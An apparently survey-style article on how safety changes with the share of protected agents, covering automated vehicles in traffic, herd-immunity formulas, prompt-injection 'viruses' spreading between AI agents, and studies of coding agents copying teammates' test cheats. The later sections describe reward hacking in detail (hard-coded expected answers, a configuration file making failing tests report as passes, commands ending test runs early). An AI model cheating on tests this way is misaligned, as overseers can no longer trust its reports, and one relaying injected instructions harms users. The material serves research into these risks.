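| Share of robot vehicles | Baseline network | Robots control 4 of 14 intersections | Robots control 12 of 14 |
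|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.89 | 3.14 | 1.58 |
| 40% | 4.43 | 3.39 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 3.92 | 2.48 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 2.82 | 1.06 | 0.60 |

In the baseline network, collisions fell steadily as the share rose. The decline was less steady in the other two columns, with small increases at 40 or 60 percent. Control of the intersections affected collisions more than the share of robots did. With robots controlling 12 intersections, a 20 percent share was safer than an 80 percent share in the baseline. The rates are much higher than in real driving, where far fewer than one in fifteen vehicles crash on a short trip, so only the comparisons between them are informative.

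### Real drivers among automated trucks

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested real drivers instead of programmed ones. In late 2025, 63 people drove a simulated motorway using a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. Each was to drive the route four times, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the surrounding vehicles, in random order. The motorway had one of four lane layouts, three of which reserved a lane for automated vehicles near the ramps.

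The share of trucks had no detectable effect on conflicts, defined as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less with the vehicle ahead. The estimated rate stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 100 kilometres at all four shares. But there were only 113 conflicts, or about 28 for each share, so a difference of a third in the conflict rate between two shares could easily go undetected. The result is therefore better evidence against a large peak in the rate than against a modest slope.

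Drivers left more room as the share of automated cars rose. When the share was 20 percent, they spent 28.5 percent of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle. At 80 percent, this fell to 18.1 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the types of vehicles that drivers ended up behind. Time behind trucks rose from 8 to 48 percent of following time, and drivers followed closely for 13 percent of the time behind a truck, compared with 28 percent behind a car. How closely they followed a given type of vehicle did not change significantly with the share.

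If those two rates had stayed the same, the change in leaders alone would have reduced close following from about 27 to 21 percent, somewhat more than half of the observed drop. The rest could be noise, or a small change in driving habits that the experiment could not detect.

Gaps could lengthen without conflicts becoming less frequent because the two arise in different situations. Most of the conflicts happened near the ramps, when someone closed quickly on a slower vehicle, and a comfortable gap during steady following does little to prevent that. The reserved lanes had no detectable effect on conflicts or following distance, but with 15 to 17 drivers for each layout, Chen and colleagues could have detected only large differences. Shin and colleagues' case for separate lanes therefore still lacks support from real drivers, but these results don't refute it.

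It is also unclear whether people would give real trucks the same room. Chen and colleagues note that in studies on actual roads, drivers followed vans and light trucks more closely than they followed cars. People tend to underestimate distances in a headset, and the back of a 15-metre truck fills much of the view.

### The crash record at a very low share

Real-world crash data cover only roads where automated cars are a very small share of traffic. Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities, reported in September 2026 on more than 270 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

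Nearly all of those other drivers were human. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that even in September 2026, Waymo's busiest month in California, it completed only about 51,000 rides a day there, or roughly one for every 760 residents. A Waymo car therefore achieves most of its safety advantage with almost no other automated cars around it, which is strong evidence that much of a vehicle's safety does not depend on automated cars reaching a threshold share of traffic. An earlier Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Radio warnings between cars were meant to prevent these crashes, but Waymo's cars achieved this reduction without communicating with other cars.

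Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that the most catastrophic crashes are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles contain few of them.

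Waymo's safety record has held up as its fleet has grown. Its reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent at both 170 million and 220 million miles driven. These are running totals, so a change in the latest few months would barely show. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). Automated cars were a tiny share of traffic throughout, so neither result measures how safety changes as that share rises.

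The formula for average harm from the previous section gives a rough projection. Suppose the 82 percent figure applies to crashes between two vehicles, so that h₁, the risk when one of them is automated, is 0.18 times h₀, the risk when neither is. Suppose also that two automated cars are no safer with each other than with a human driver. Injury crashes would then fall by about 16 percent at an automated share of 10 percent, and by about 62 percent at a share of 50 percent. Going from 90 to 100 percent would remove less than another 1 percent of the original total. Radios in cars follow the opposite pattern, since almost all of their benefit comes at high shares.

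The projection counts crashes per mile, and robotaxis may add miles. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. If each ride replaced a trip that someone would otherwise have driven, the same amount of travel would take almost twice as many miles, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile would be about 64 percent instead of 82. The projection also omits failures that affect a whole fleet at once, such as many cars stalling together.

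### Why simulation results differ

Taken at face value, the simulations cover most of the shapes that S(p) can take. The curve is gradual in Fan's baseline, seems to have a threshold in the roundabout, peaks in the middle on the freeway, and is flat within the noise at the intersection. Much of this disagreement comes from choices that researchers made before running the simulations.

The assumed driving style of the automated cars is probably the most important factor. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, automated cars follow 0.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front and human drivers 3.28 seconds behind. At the freeway's average speed of 34 km/h, those gaps are about 6 metres and 34 metres. In recordings at almost the same speed, Lyu and colleagues found that real automated cars kept longer gaps than people did. Rajia, Naka and colleagues (2025), in *Crash Risk Assessment in a Mixed Traffic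 Environment*, also found larger gaps in recordings of Lyft and Waymo vehicles. Using these gaps, their model gave two estimates of the reduction in crash risk at a 75 percent share of automated cars, 33.8 and 66.3 percent. Ciaramaglia and colleagues assume that automated cars react instantly and see further ahead than people, which makes traffic in their model more stable. A peak in the middle of the curve may therefore reflect cars that drive more aggressively than any company's cars do today.

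Automated cars also need to predict what people will do, and a simulation can make that unrealistically easy. In one version of the roundabout, Lin and colleagues gave their cars a prediction model identical to the one that moved the simulated human drivers, and the collision rate at a half share fell from 2 percent to zero. When they used a cruder model of human uncertainty at the same share, the cars hesitated and got in each other's way, and the rate rose to 11 percent.

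The studies also disagree because they treat rear-end crashes differently. Even a car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety exactly depends on the driver behind it to avoid hitting it. Shin and colleagues attribute the rear-end conflicts in their simulation to automated cars accelerating and pulling away more sharply than the people following them expect. They left out rear-end conflicts in which the automated car was behind, assuming it would avoid them, whereas Fan counted every vehicle that collided. A study that mainly counts conflicts in which a human driver follows an automated car will tend to find a peak when about half the cars are automated, because such pairs are most common then. A study that counts all crashes may find a steady decline as the automated share rises.

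In most simulations, human drivers behave the same whatever the share of automated vehicles, but real people may adapt. Chen and colleagues review simulator experiments in which drivers followed the vehicle ahead more closely when they were next to a platoon of automated vehicles with short gaps, and others in which they did so as the share of automated vehicles rose. They found no such change in their own experiment, perhaps because their trucks kept longer gaps. Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024) worry in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles' Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios* that people will take more risks around automated cars because they overestimate the cars' ability to avoid a crash.

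Even modest adaptation by human drivers could offset the early gains. In the projection from Waymo's record, a 10 percent share of automated cars reduced injury crashes by 16 percent. If human drivers had meanwhile become careless enough to have 19 percent more crashes with one another, the total would not have fallen. Each automated car would still be far safer than a human driver, so Waymo's record would look as good as before.

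No study has yet measured on public roads how safety changes as automated cars become common. Joe-Wong and colleagues found little reliable crash data for their simulator because there were so few automated cars, and they warn that results from one road layout may not apply to another. Waymo's cars have since driven far more miles, but the resulting data measure the safety of those cars among human drivers and provide little evidence about how often human drivers crash with each other as automated cars become common. The driving-simulator sessions lasted about an hour, while driving habits may take years to change. The first real-world evidence could come from cities where robotaxis are concentrated in a few districts. Researchers could compare crashes between human drivers on streets with many robotaxis and on similar streets with few, before and after the fleet arrived.

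## Herd immunity: when protecting some agents protects all

When harm spreads from one agent to the next, an agent that resists it also protects agents it never meets, because the harm can no longer reach them through that agent. Epidemiologists call this indirect protection herd immunity. *Global control of COVID-19* describes an early demonstration from 1923, in which Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. About 97 percent of the mice died in cages where none were immunised, and 33 percent died where all were. When a third of the mice in a cage were immunised, 57 percent died, compared with the roughly 76 percent expected if immunisation had protected only the immunised mice.

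### Deriving the threshold

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of others that one infected individual infects when nobody is immune. Suppose that a share p of the population is immune and that contacts are random. Of the R₀ individuals who would have caught the infection, a fraction p now resist it, so each case leads on average to

R = R₀(1 − p)

new ones. If R is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last. If R is below 1, each is smaller and the infection dies out. Setting R to 1 gives the herd immunity threshold,

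p = 1 − 1/R₀.

Protection often works only some of the time. Let c be the share of the population that receives it, and let E be its efficacy, the fraction of recipients it makes immune. The immune share is then cE, and the coverage needed is

c = (1 − 1/R₀) / E.

| R₀ | Coverage needed if E = 1 | Coverage needed if E = 0.9 | New infections per case if everyone is covered and E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
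| 3 | 67% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 92% | Impossible | 1.2 |

At R₀ = 12, the value for measles in *An open-data-driven agent-based model to simulate infectious disease outbreaks*, the second formula gives a required coverage of 102 percent. Even if everyone gets the protection, one in ten stays susceptible, and each case still infects 1.2 others. No coverage is enough once R₀ exceeds 1/(1 − E), which is 10 for E = 0.9. Similarly, a measles vaccine that is 95 percent effective can produce herd immunity only up to an R₀ of about 19, according to *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, which considers R₀ values as high as 60.

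### What happens below the threshold

Immune agents also help before their share reaches the threshold. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, use a model of AI agents that chat in random pairs and can pass each other a harmful image. In each round, half the agents ask questions and the other half answer. An infected asker infects its partner with probability β, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ. The infected share r changes at the rate

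dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr.

An infected agent is the asker half the time and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R₀ = β/(2γ). If β is less than 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 1 − 1/R₀.

We can add a permanently immune share p to this model by replacing 1 − r with 1 − p − r. For R₀ = 3, an unprotected agent is then infected 67 percent of the time at p = 0, 56 percent at p = 0.25, 33 percent at p = 0.5 and 17 percent at p = 0.6. The figure is zero from p = 0.67 upward. The agent's safety therefore rises more and more steeply as p approaches this threshold, but does not jump there.

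### What the formula assumes

*Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* indicates that the formula applies to simple models. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that R₀ is constant, and that immune people don't pass the infection on.

Clustering breaks the first assumption. Suppose 1,000 agents work in ten teams of 100 and interact almost entirely within their own team. If eight teams are immune and two are not, p is 0.8, well above the threshold for R₀ = 3. But in the two unprotected teams, each infected agent still infects almost three others at first. If 80 percent of each team were immune, R would be 0.6 in every team. Highly connected agents also make spread easier, as *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) notes, so it matters which agents are immune as well as how many.

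R₀ grows with the population if each agent's number of contacts does. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives the example of a forum where every agent reads every post. If each reader has a 10 percent chance of infection, R₀ is about 1 with 11 agents, 10 with 101 and 100 with 1,001. The herd immunity threshold rises from zero to 90 and then 99 percent, although no individual agent is easier to infect.

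The third assumption fails for some vaccines. Poultry vaccinated against Newcastle disease can still catch and transmit the virus, according to *Herd immunity to Newcastle disease virus in poultry by vaccination*. A vaccinated bird may be safer itself without contributing fully to p.

### Immunity in AI agents

An AI agent can pick up a harmful instruction from a message or a document, store it, and later reproduce it in something another agent reads. Only immune agents, which neither act on the instruction nor relay it, count towards p here. An agent can do one without the other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), harmful instructions spread between personal assistants only through documents that their users exchanged. Among assistants running on one DeepSeek model, 98 percent took up the attacker's goal, but only 71 percent retained enough to pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*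 describes the opposite case, in which uncompromised agents amplify what a compromised one has written.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such spread succeeds for ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. An infected agent exchanged messages with a new agent, and the conversation history was then wiped, so the idea could survive only in the new agent's files. R₀ is the probability that a meeting causes infection multiplied by the number of others each agent meets, and the idea tends to spread when R₀ is above 1. In one set of tests, the probability of infection was 55 percent when the infected agent had the idea in a file that loads at the start of every session, and 17 percent when it was in another file. With five contacts each, R₀ would be 2.75 in the first case, so the herd immunity threshold would be 64 percent. In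 the second case, R₀ would be 0.85, and the idea would die out without any immunity.

Other estimates of R₀ vary widely. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which simulated groups of 30 assistants, those infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others each, which implies thresholds between 23 and 52 percent. *AgentWorm* (2026) models an R₀ of 21 to 32, assuming five contacts per cycle and a 5 percent chance per cycle that somebody cleans up an infected agent. The threshold would then be 95 to 97 percent, which is out of reach with E = 0.9. Quick clean-up can make up for a large shortfall in immunity. If half of the infected agents were cleaned up each cycle, the same equations would give an R₀ of about 1.6 to 2.4 and a threshold of 36 to 58 percent.

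Individual agents also differ widely from these averages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53 percent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20 percent that spread the virus most caused 69 percent of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. Protecting widely read agents first would probably stop an outbreak at a lower p than protecting agents at random.

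Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000 that appeared to be attempts to start it. In almost every case, a few accounts wrote most of the related posts, and activity died down when those accounts stopped posting. R was evidently below 1 there, at least for the messages people had tried by March 2026.

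### Warnings, false memories and their cost

The best evidence that an agent can be made immune comes from a test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who added a short warning to agents' standing instructions. The warning described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. None of the four test messages spread among agents with the warning. The researchers then searched automatically for messages that could overcome the warning, trying more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. None got further than one agent. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on, so the warning prevented relaying more reliably than it prevented harm.

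Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partner to remove the idea from its files, which shortens infections and lowers R further. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the messages without a warning, even when they were in its own instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Every agent that received a message in the warning test had been warned, so the experiment provides an estimate of E but no direct evidence of herd immunity when only some agents are warned.

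*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of defence and their side effects. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and an attacker sent one of them an instruction that could lead to an explosion. Some teams had general safety instructions, and others had "vaccines", which were false memories of safely handling a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which agents only had to refuse, and an active version, in which they also had to warn or help protect the others. A separate test measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table averages the results over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

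| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents suspicious of everybody, while the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. The active vaccine did better than the passive one, as we would expect if warnings protect other agents, but the difference is less than twice its standard error. Results depended on the model. With GPT-4o mini, the passive vaccine did not help, and the active one raised the success rate from 50 to 86 percent.

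Peigné and colleagues gave each defence to all seven agents, so they compared p = 0 with p = 1 and tested no values in between. Their results also suggest measuring how the warning in *Mind Viruses* affects ordinary cooperation, because it is a standing instruction, the kind of defence that made the older models they tested refuse harmless requests.

### Protection that spreads by itself

A small share of protected agents can be enough if the protection also spreads from agent to agent. In Wu and colleagues' Cowpox defence, the defender controls a few agents that check their own answers for signs of the harmful image. When one of these agents detects the image, it produces a harmless "cure" image that other agents are more likely to select and share than the harmful one.

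Without defenders, infection peaked at 99 percent or more of agents and was still at least 94 percent in round 50. With 4 defenders among 128 agents, or about 3 percent, it peaked at between 55 and 78 percent, depending on the attack and the type of cure, and fell to 3 percent or less by round 50. But between 84 and 92 percent of agents had been infected at some point by round 32. For a typical agent, Cowpox shortened the infection but did not prevent it. With 16 defenders, the peak fell to about 40 percent.

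Wu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of their model, the infection disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones. This condition doesn't require a minimum share of defenders, but with more defenders, one of them encounters the harmful image sooner, so the cure starts spreading earlier. However, the defence can make conversations monotonous as the same cure images circulate, and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) objects that a shared cure doesn't restore agents' original, varied behaviour.

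Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports something similar on a live internal platform, where more than 100 agents acted for different people. In one test, a malicious message reached all six agents in the group and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit their activity limits. Elsewhere on the platform, a few agents began posting security warnings without specific instructions. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

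Microsoft Research credits this small fraction of agents with limiting the spread of attacks. It doesn't say how large the fraction was and didn't run a comparison platform without the cautious agents, so we can't derive a threshold. False warnings spread in the same way. When the researchers planted a claim that one agent was behaving suspiciously, 42 agents wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes.

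### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Attackers can study a defence and look for ways around it, so E can fall even if the agents don't change. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that was highly effective against the company's earlier models. Newer models are more resistant, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material the agents read still succeeded in 3 to 4 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 3.77 percent success rate would have a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI has said such attacks may never be fully solved.

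Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about their own setting. They argue that a harmful image is harder to make than a cure because it must both get selected and cause harm. When they released a new version of the harmful image designed to beat the cure, infection rose again but reached a lower peak. They report only one such adaptation, in one simulated environment.

A protection with an efficacy of 0.9 may not stop every outbreak if the agents are identical, because a message that gets past one agent may get past all of them. Suppose R₀ is 5 and every agent has the protection. If the agents differ, each harmful message might get past one agent in ten, so R is 0.5 and every outbreak dies out. If they are identical, every agent might block the same nine messages in ten and let the tenth through, which would then spread with R = 5, as if there were no protection. Real agents fall somewhere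 in between, because copies of one model can have different instructions and memories, which Papadopoulos and colleagues found affect infection rates.

Having many copies of one model also has an advantage, since its maker can update them all at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI released a retrained model for its browser agent after finding a new class of attack. With R₀ = 3 and E = 0.9, a maker whose model ran three quarters of all agents could take the population past the threshold with one update, if its agents were well mixed with the rest. Wiping agents' memories would be less reliable, because infected documents can reinfect them. In one *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulation, a single document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

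R₀ describes infections that can pass in a single contact, but some behaviour spreads only after several. Peigné and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can shift after repeated exposure. On Microsoft's platform, an attacker used three accounts that vouched for one another, and many agents took their agreement as confirmation and gave up private information. If an agent changes only after hearing from two infected partners, one infected agent may convert nobody at any p, while a group of them may convert many. Copying cheats and switching to match a majority may work this way. If so, the outcome depends on how many agents misbehave at the start as well as on how many are immune.

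## How agents respond to seeing others break the rules

In Vaid's experiments, agents that seldom cheated began to cheat nearly always after one cheat was accepted, but other researchers found a much smaller effect when they gave agents a misbehaving teammate. Comparing these results helps show whether an agent responds to the overall share of rule-breakers, the share among nearby agents, or any single example of successful cheating.

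### The effect of one accepted cheat

Vaid filed the designs and predictions of all 17 experiments in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The first 14 used only gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, so most of the detailed findings are about that model.

The programming problems came from a collection called ImpossibleBench, and each had one faulty test. Agents had instructions not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or write ABORT and explain the problem.

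In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. On these problems, that meant it labelled cheats as accepted and correct programs as rejected. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, using 78 agents for each combination of model and number. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

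| Accepted cheats in view | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points, and the next two together raised it by only 4 to 10. That is less than we would expect if every cheat had the same independent chance of persuading an agent. With gpt-5.6-terra, the first cheat halved the fraction of agents that stayed honest, from 83 to 42 percent. At that rate, two more would have cut it to about 11 percent, but 32 percent stayed honest. Some agents, or some problems, seem to be resistant no matter how many cheats are in view.

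The five OpenAI models and two small open models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

With no cheats in view, gpt-5.6-luna still cheated 44 percent of the time, which is surprisingly high for a model that cheated only 7 percent of the time alone. Vaid traced such cheating to one sentence in the instructions, according to which the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the lone agents that read this sentence, 30 of 68 (also 44 percent) cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not read the sentence. The sentence also explains how cheating began in teams that started with an empty file, where a third of the agents cheated in the first round. A team's instructions can therefore create some of the danger before any member has misbehaved.

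### Permission and method

An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted can learn both that the system tolerates cheating and that this approach works. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 96 percent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. When Vaid added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68 percent still cheated.

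In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's label, 59 (34 percent) cheated too. That rate is far lower than when the cheat had been accepted, but several times the 6 percent rate when the file was empty and there was no acceptance sentence. Catching a cheat but leaving it where other agents can read it therefore prevents only some of the further cheating. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected code would prevent the rest.

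The acceptance label also seems to increase cheating partly by hiding the fault in the test. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent with gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent with gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent with gpt-5.6-luna. Telling gpt-4.1 that the file was just for information lowered cheating slightly, from 86 to 80 percent.

Agents often wrote that earlier acceptance made the cheat permissible, but their written reasoning may not reflect what caused their behaviour. Vaid therefore looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the pattern of activity that appears when the model reads that cheating is permitted. On a scale where 0 is the model working alone and 1 is the model reading that cheating is permitted, the average was 0.49 with an accepted cheat in view and 0.35 with an unlabelled one. The uncertainty ranges overlap,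 so this is weak evidence that acceptance works as permission, and the experiments with different labels provide stronger evidence.

Seeing an accepted cheat can make agents more likely to cheat on other tasks. When agents were given a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat, and 32 percent if its file had been empty. Replacing an agent after it has seen a cheat may therefore remove most of the influence, at least if the new agent can't see the cheat itself.

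Whether the rule-breaker is punished also affects how agents respond. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation, with certified suppliers costing nearly twice as much as others. When a message mentioned that another office had just paid a fine for using an uncertified supplier, compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. When the message said the other office had escaped an audit, compliance fell significantly in only two models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

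Seeing a rule-breaker punished therefore made some agents safer than seeing no rule-breaker. In Vaid's experiment, however, most agents copied a cheat even after reading that its author had been penalised. One likely reason for the difference is that choosing the cheaper supplier takes no skill, so the purchasing agents learned only about the consequences, while Vaid's agents also learned how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Okamoto and colleagues' messages also changed the apparent risk of a fine, so their results can't show how much agents care about what others do.

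### When a teammate only talks

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, studied how agents respond to a teammate that describes its behaviour without showing any code. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents on the same model and a scripted fourth member. The three agents had separate coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions. Once all three had run their tests, the fourth member posted one message or stayed silent. In some teams it said it had written in the expected answer and that "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In others it said it had followed the instructions, left the test failing and explained this in its report.

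On average, 66.2 percent of agents cheated with the dishonest teammate, 62.9 percent with the silent one and 55.7 percent with the honest one. The table gives the percentages by model, each based on 60 agents.

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Dishonest teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0 | 78.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
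| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3 | 100 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the average effect comes from DeepSeek, which accounts for two thirds of the reduction with an honest teammate and nearly all of the increase with a dishonest one. Qwen's results changed in the same directions, but neither change was statistically significant.

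Some agents copied both the teammate's cheating and its excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7 percent called cheating normal after the teammate's dishonest message, compared with 3.4 percent when the teammate was silent. They often described it as their own team's custom, although they had heard from only one member. The two Claude models instead reported the teammate's cheating to the user in 87 to 97 percent of cases, while no other model did so in more than 20 percent.

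### Why the two effects differ so much

A teammate's message could not have made many of the agents in Ozer and colleagues' teams cheat more, because they were going to cheat anyway. Of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 86 percent passed the contradictory test on their first run, so they had written in the expected answer before the teammate sent the message. None of them ever read it. Two thirds of the Kimi agents had also passed the test by then, compared with a fifth of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents.

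Ozer and colleagues' instructions probably caused much of this early cheating. They told each agent that it had already failed three times, that the team lead had criticized it, and that its task would be accepted when all tests passed. In Vaid's experiments, a similar sentence about acceptance was enough to make many lone agents cheat. Ozer and colleagues' instructions also prohibited changing the test file but not writing in an expected answer, which Vaid's rule explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time in Ozer and colleagues' teams, even when its teammate was silent. But it must sometimes have behaved honestly in Vaid's experiments, because it cheated more when it could see an accepted cheat than when it couldn't.

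Seeing a usable solution also makes agents much more likely to cheat. When gpt-5.6-luna could see a teammate's cheat, with no label and nothing said about whether it was accepted, it cheated in 54 of 84 cases (64 percent). When the teammate also recommended the approach in the team chat, it cheated in 53 of 84, so a message like the one Ozer and colleagues used added nothing once the code was visible. Across these separate experiments, cheating rose from about 6 to 64 percent with visible code, and to about 96 percent with official acceptance as well.

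In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the cheat rather than pasting the code. Agents also imitated cheats by other agents more often than cheats by the experimenters, in 48 of 84 cases compared with 11, so the form of the example also affects whether agents imitate it.

Cheating can spread between agents working on different tasks if the method works on those tasks too. Hu and colleagues showed agents examples of cheating taken only from problems other than their own. One method was a configuration file that makes failing tests appear as passes, which an agent can reuse on almost any problem. After seeing ten examples of this cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of cases. A hard-coded answer is useful only for one problem, so agents with separate tasks have less to gain from seeing one.

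### Which models copy

Hu and colleagues' ranking of models conflicts with the results of the other two studies. When shown three examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration trick in 52 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent. In the experiments by Vaid and by Ozer and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while the OpenAI models often cheated.

The studies used different versions of Claude, and newer versions may be more resistant. Claude Opus 5, which came between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5, copied the trick in 15 to 17 percent of cases. But Hu and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, and their trick may be harder to recognise as cheating than a written-in answer because, as they note, the configuration file resembles ordinary test equipment. When the examples instead used a command that ends the test run early and reports success, Opus 4.7 cheated in only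 15 to 19 percent of cases.

GPT-5.5's low cheating rate applied only to its first attempt. When that attempt failed and it received the error report, it went on to cheat in 15 percent of cases with three examples of the configuration trick and 25 percent with ten. Hu and colleagues caution that if a model rarely copies a trick, that may be because it can't carry it out. Vaid considers that an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time. A ranking of models from one of these experiments may not hold generally, because it depends on the version, the trick and the number of attempts.

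### Honest work that succeeds

Whether cheating grows or fades in a group depends partly on how often honest work succeeds. Hu and colleagues describe this with a formula similar to the reproduction number for a disease. Suppose each agent reads k programs that passed the tests, chosen at random, and a small share x of these are cheats. The chance of seeing exactly one cheat is about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing one, and u₀ the probability that it succeeds honestly after seeing none. In the next round, the share of cheats among passing programs is then about x multiplied by

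R = kθ₁ / u₀.

For k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if honest attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, so cheating declines. If honest attempts succeed only 30 percent of the time, R is 1.67 and cheating grows, even though each agent is just as willing to copy cheating.

Hu and colleagues tested this by having each agent learn from the one before it. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarcer, cheating persisted with several models after the original cheater had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased as agents added more code comments justifying the trick and the comments became more persuasive. In a separate test, an agent combined programs from one cheater and three honest programmers into a final one. Almost none of the final programs were cheats if an honest program had also passed the tests.

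Vaid's problems are an extreme case because no correct program can pass. In this formula u₀ would be close to zero, so there would be no honest successes to lower the proportion of cheats. The large effects in those experiments may not carry over to tasks that agents can complete honestly.

Seeing honest teammates fail can encourage agents to cheat. When gpt-5.6-luna agents saw six honest teammates whose programs had all failed, 14 percent cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. The agents were less safe than with no visible teammates, even though every teammate they saw was well behaved (a local share of 1).

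### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid also tested whether honest agents could stop the planted cheater's method from spreading in the networks of 256 agents. Each network included 64 planted honest agents, a quarter of the total, and nobody's work had a label. When the honest agents only submitted correct programs, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents also posted warnings that the test was faulty, the rate in that later round was 12 percent.

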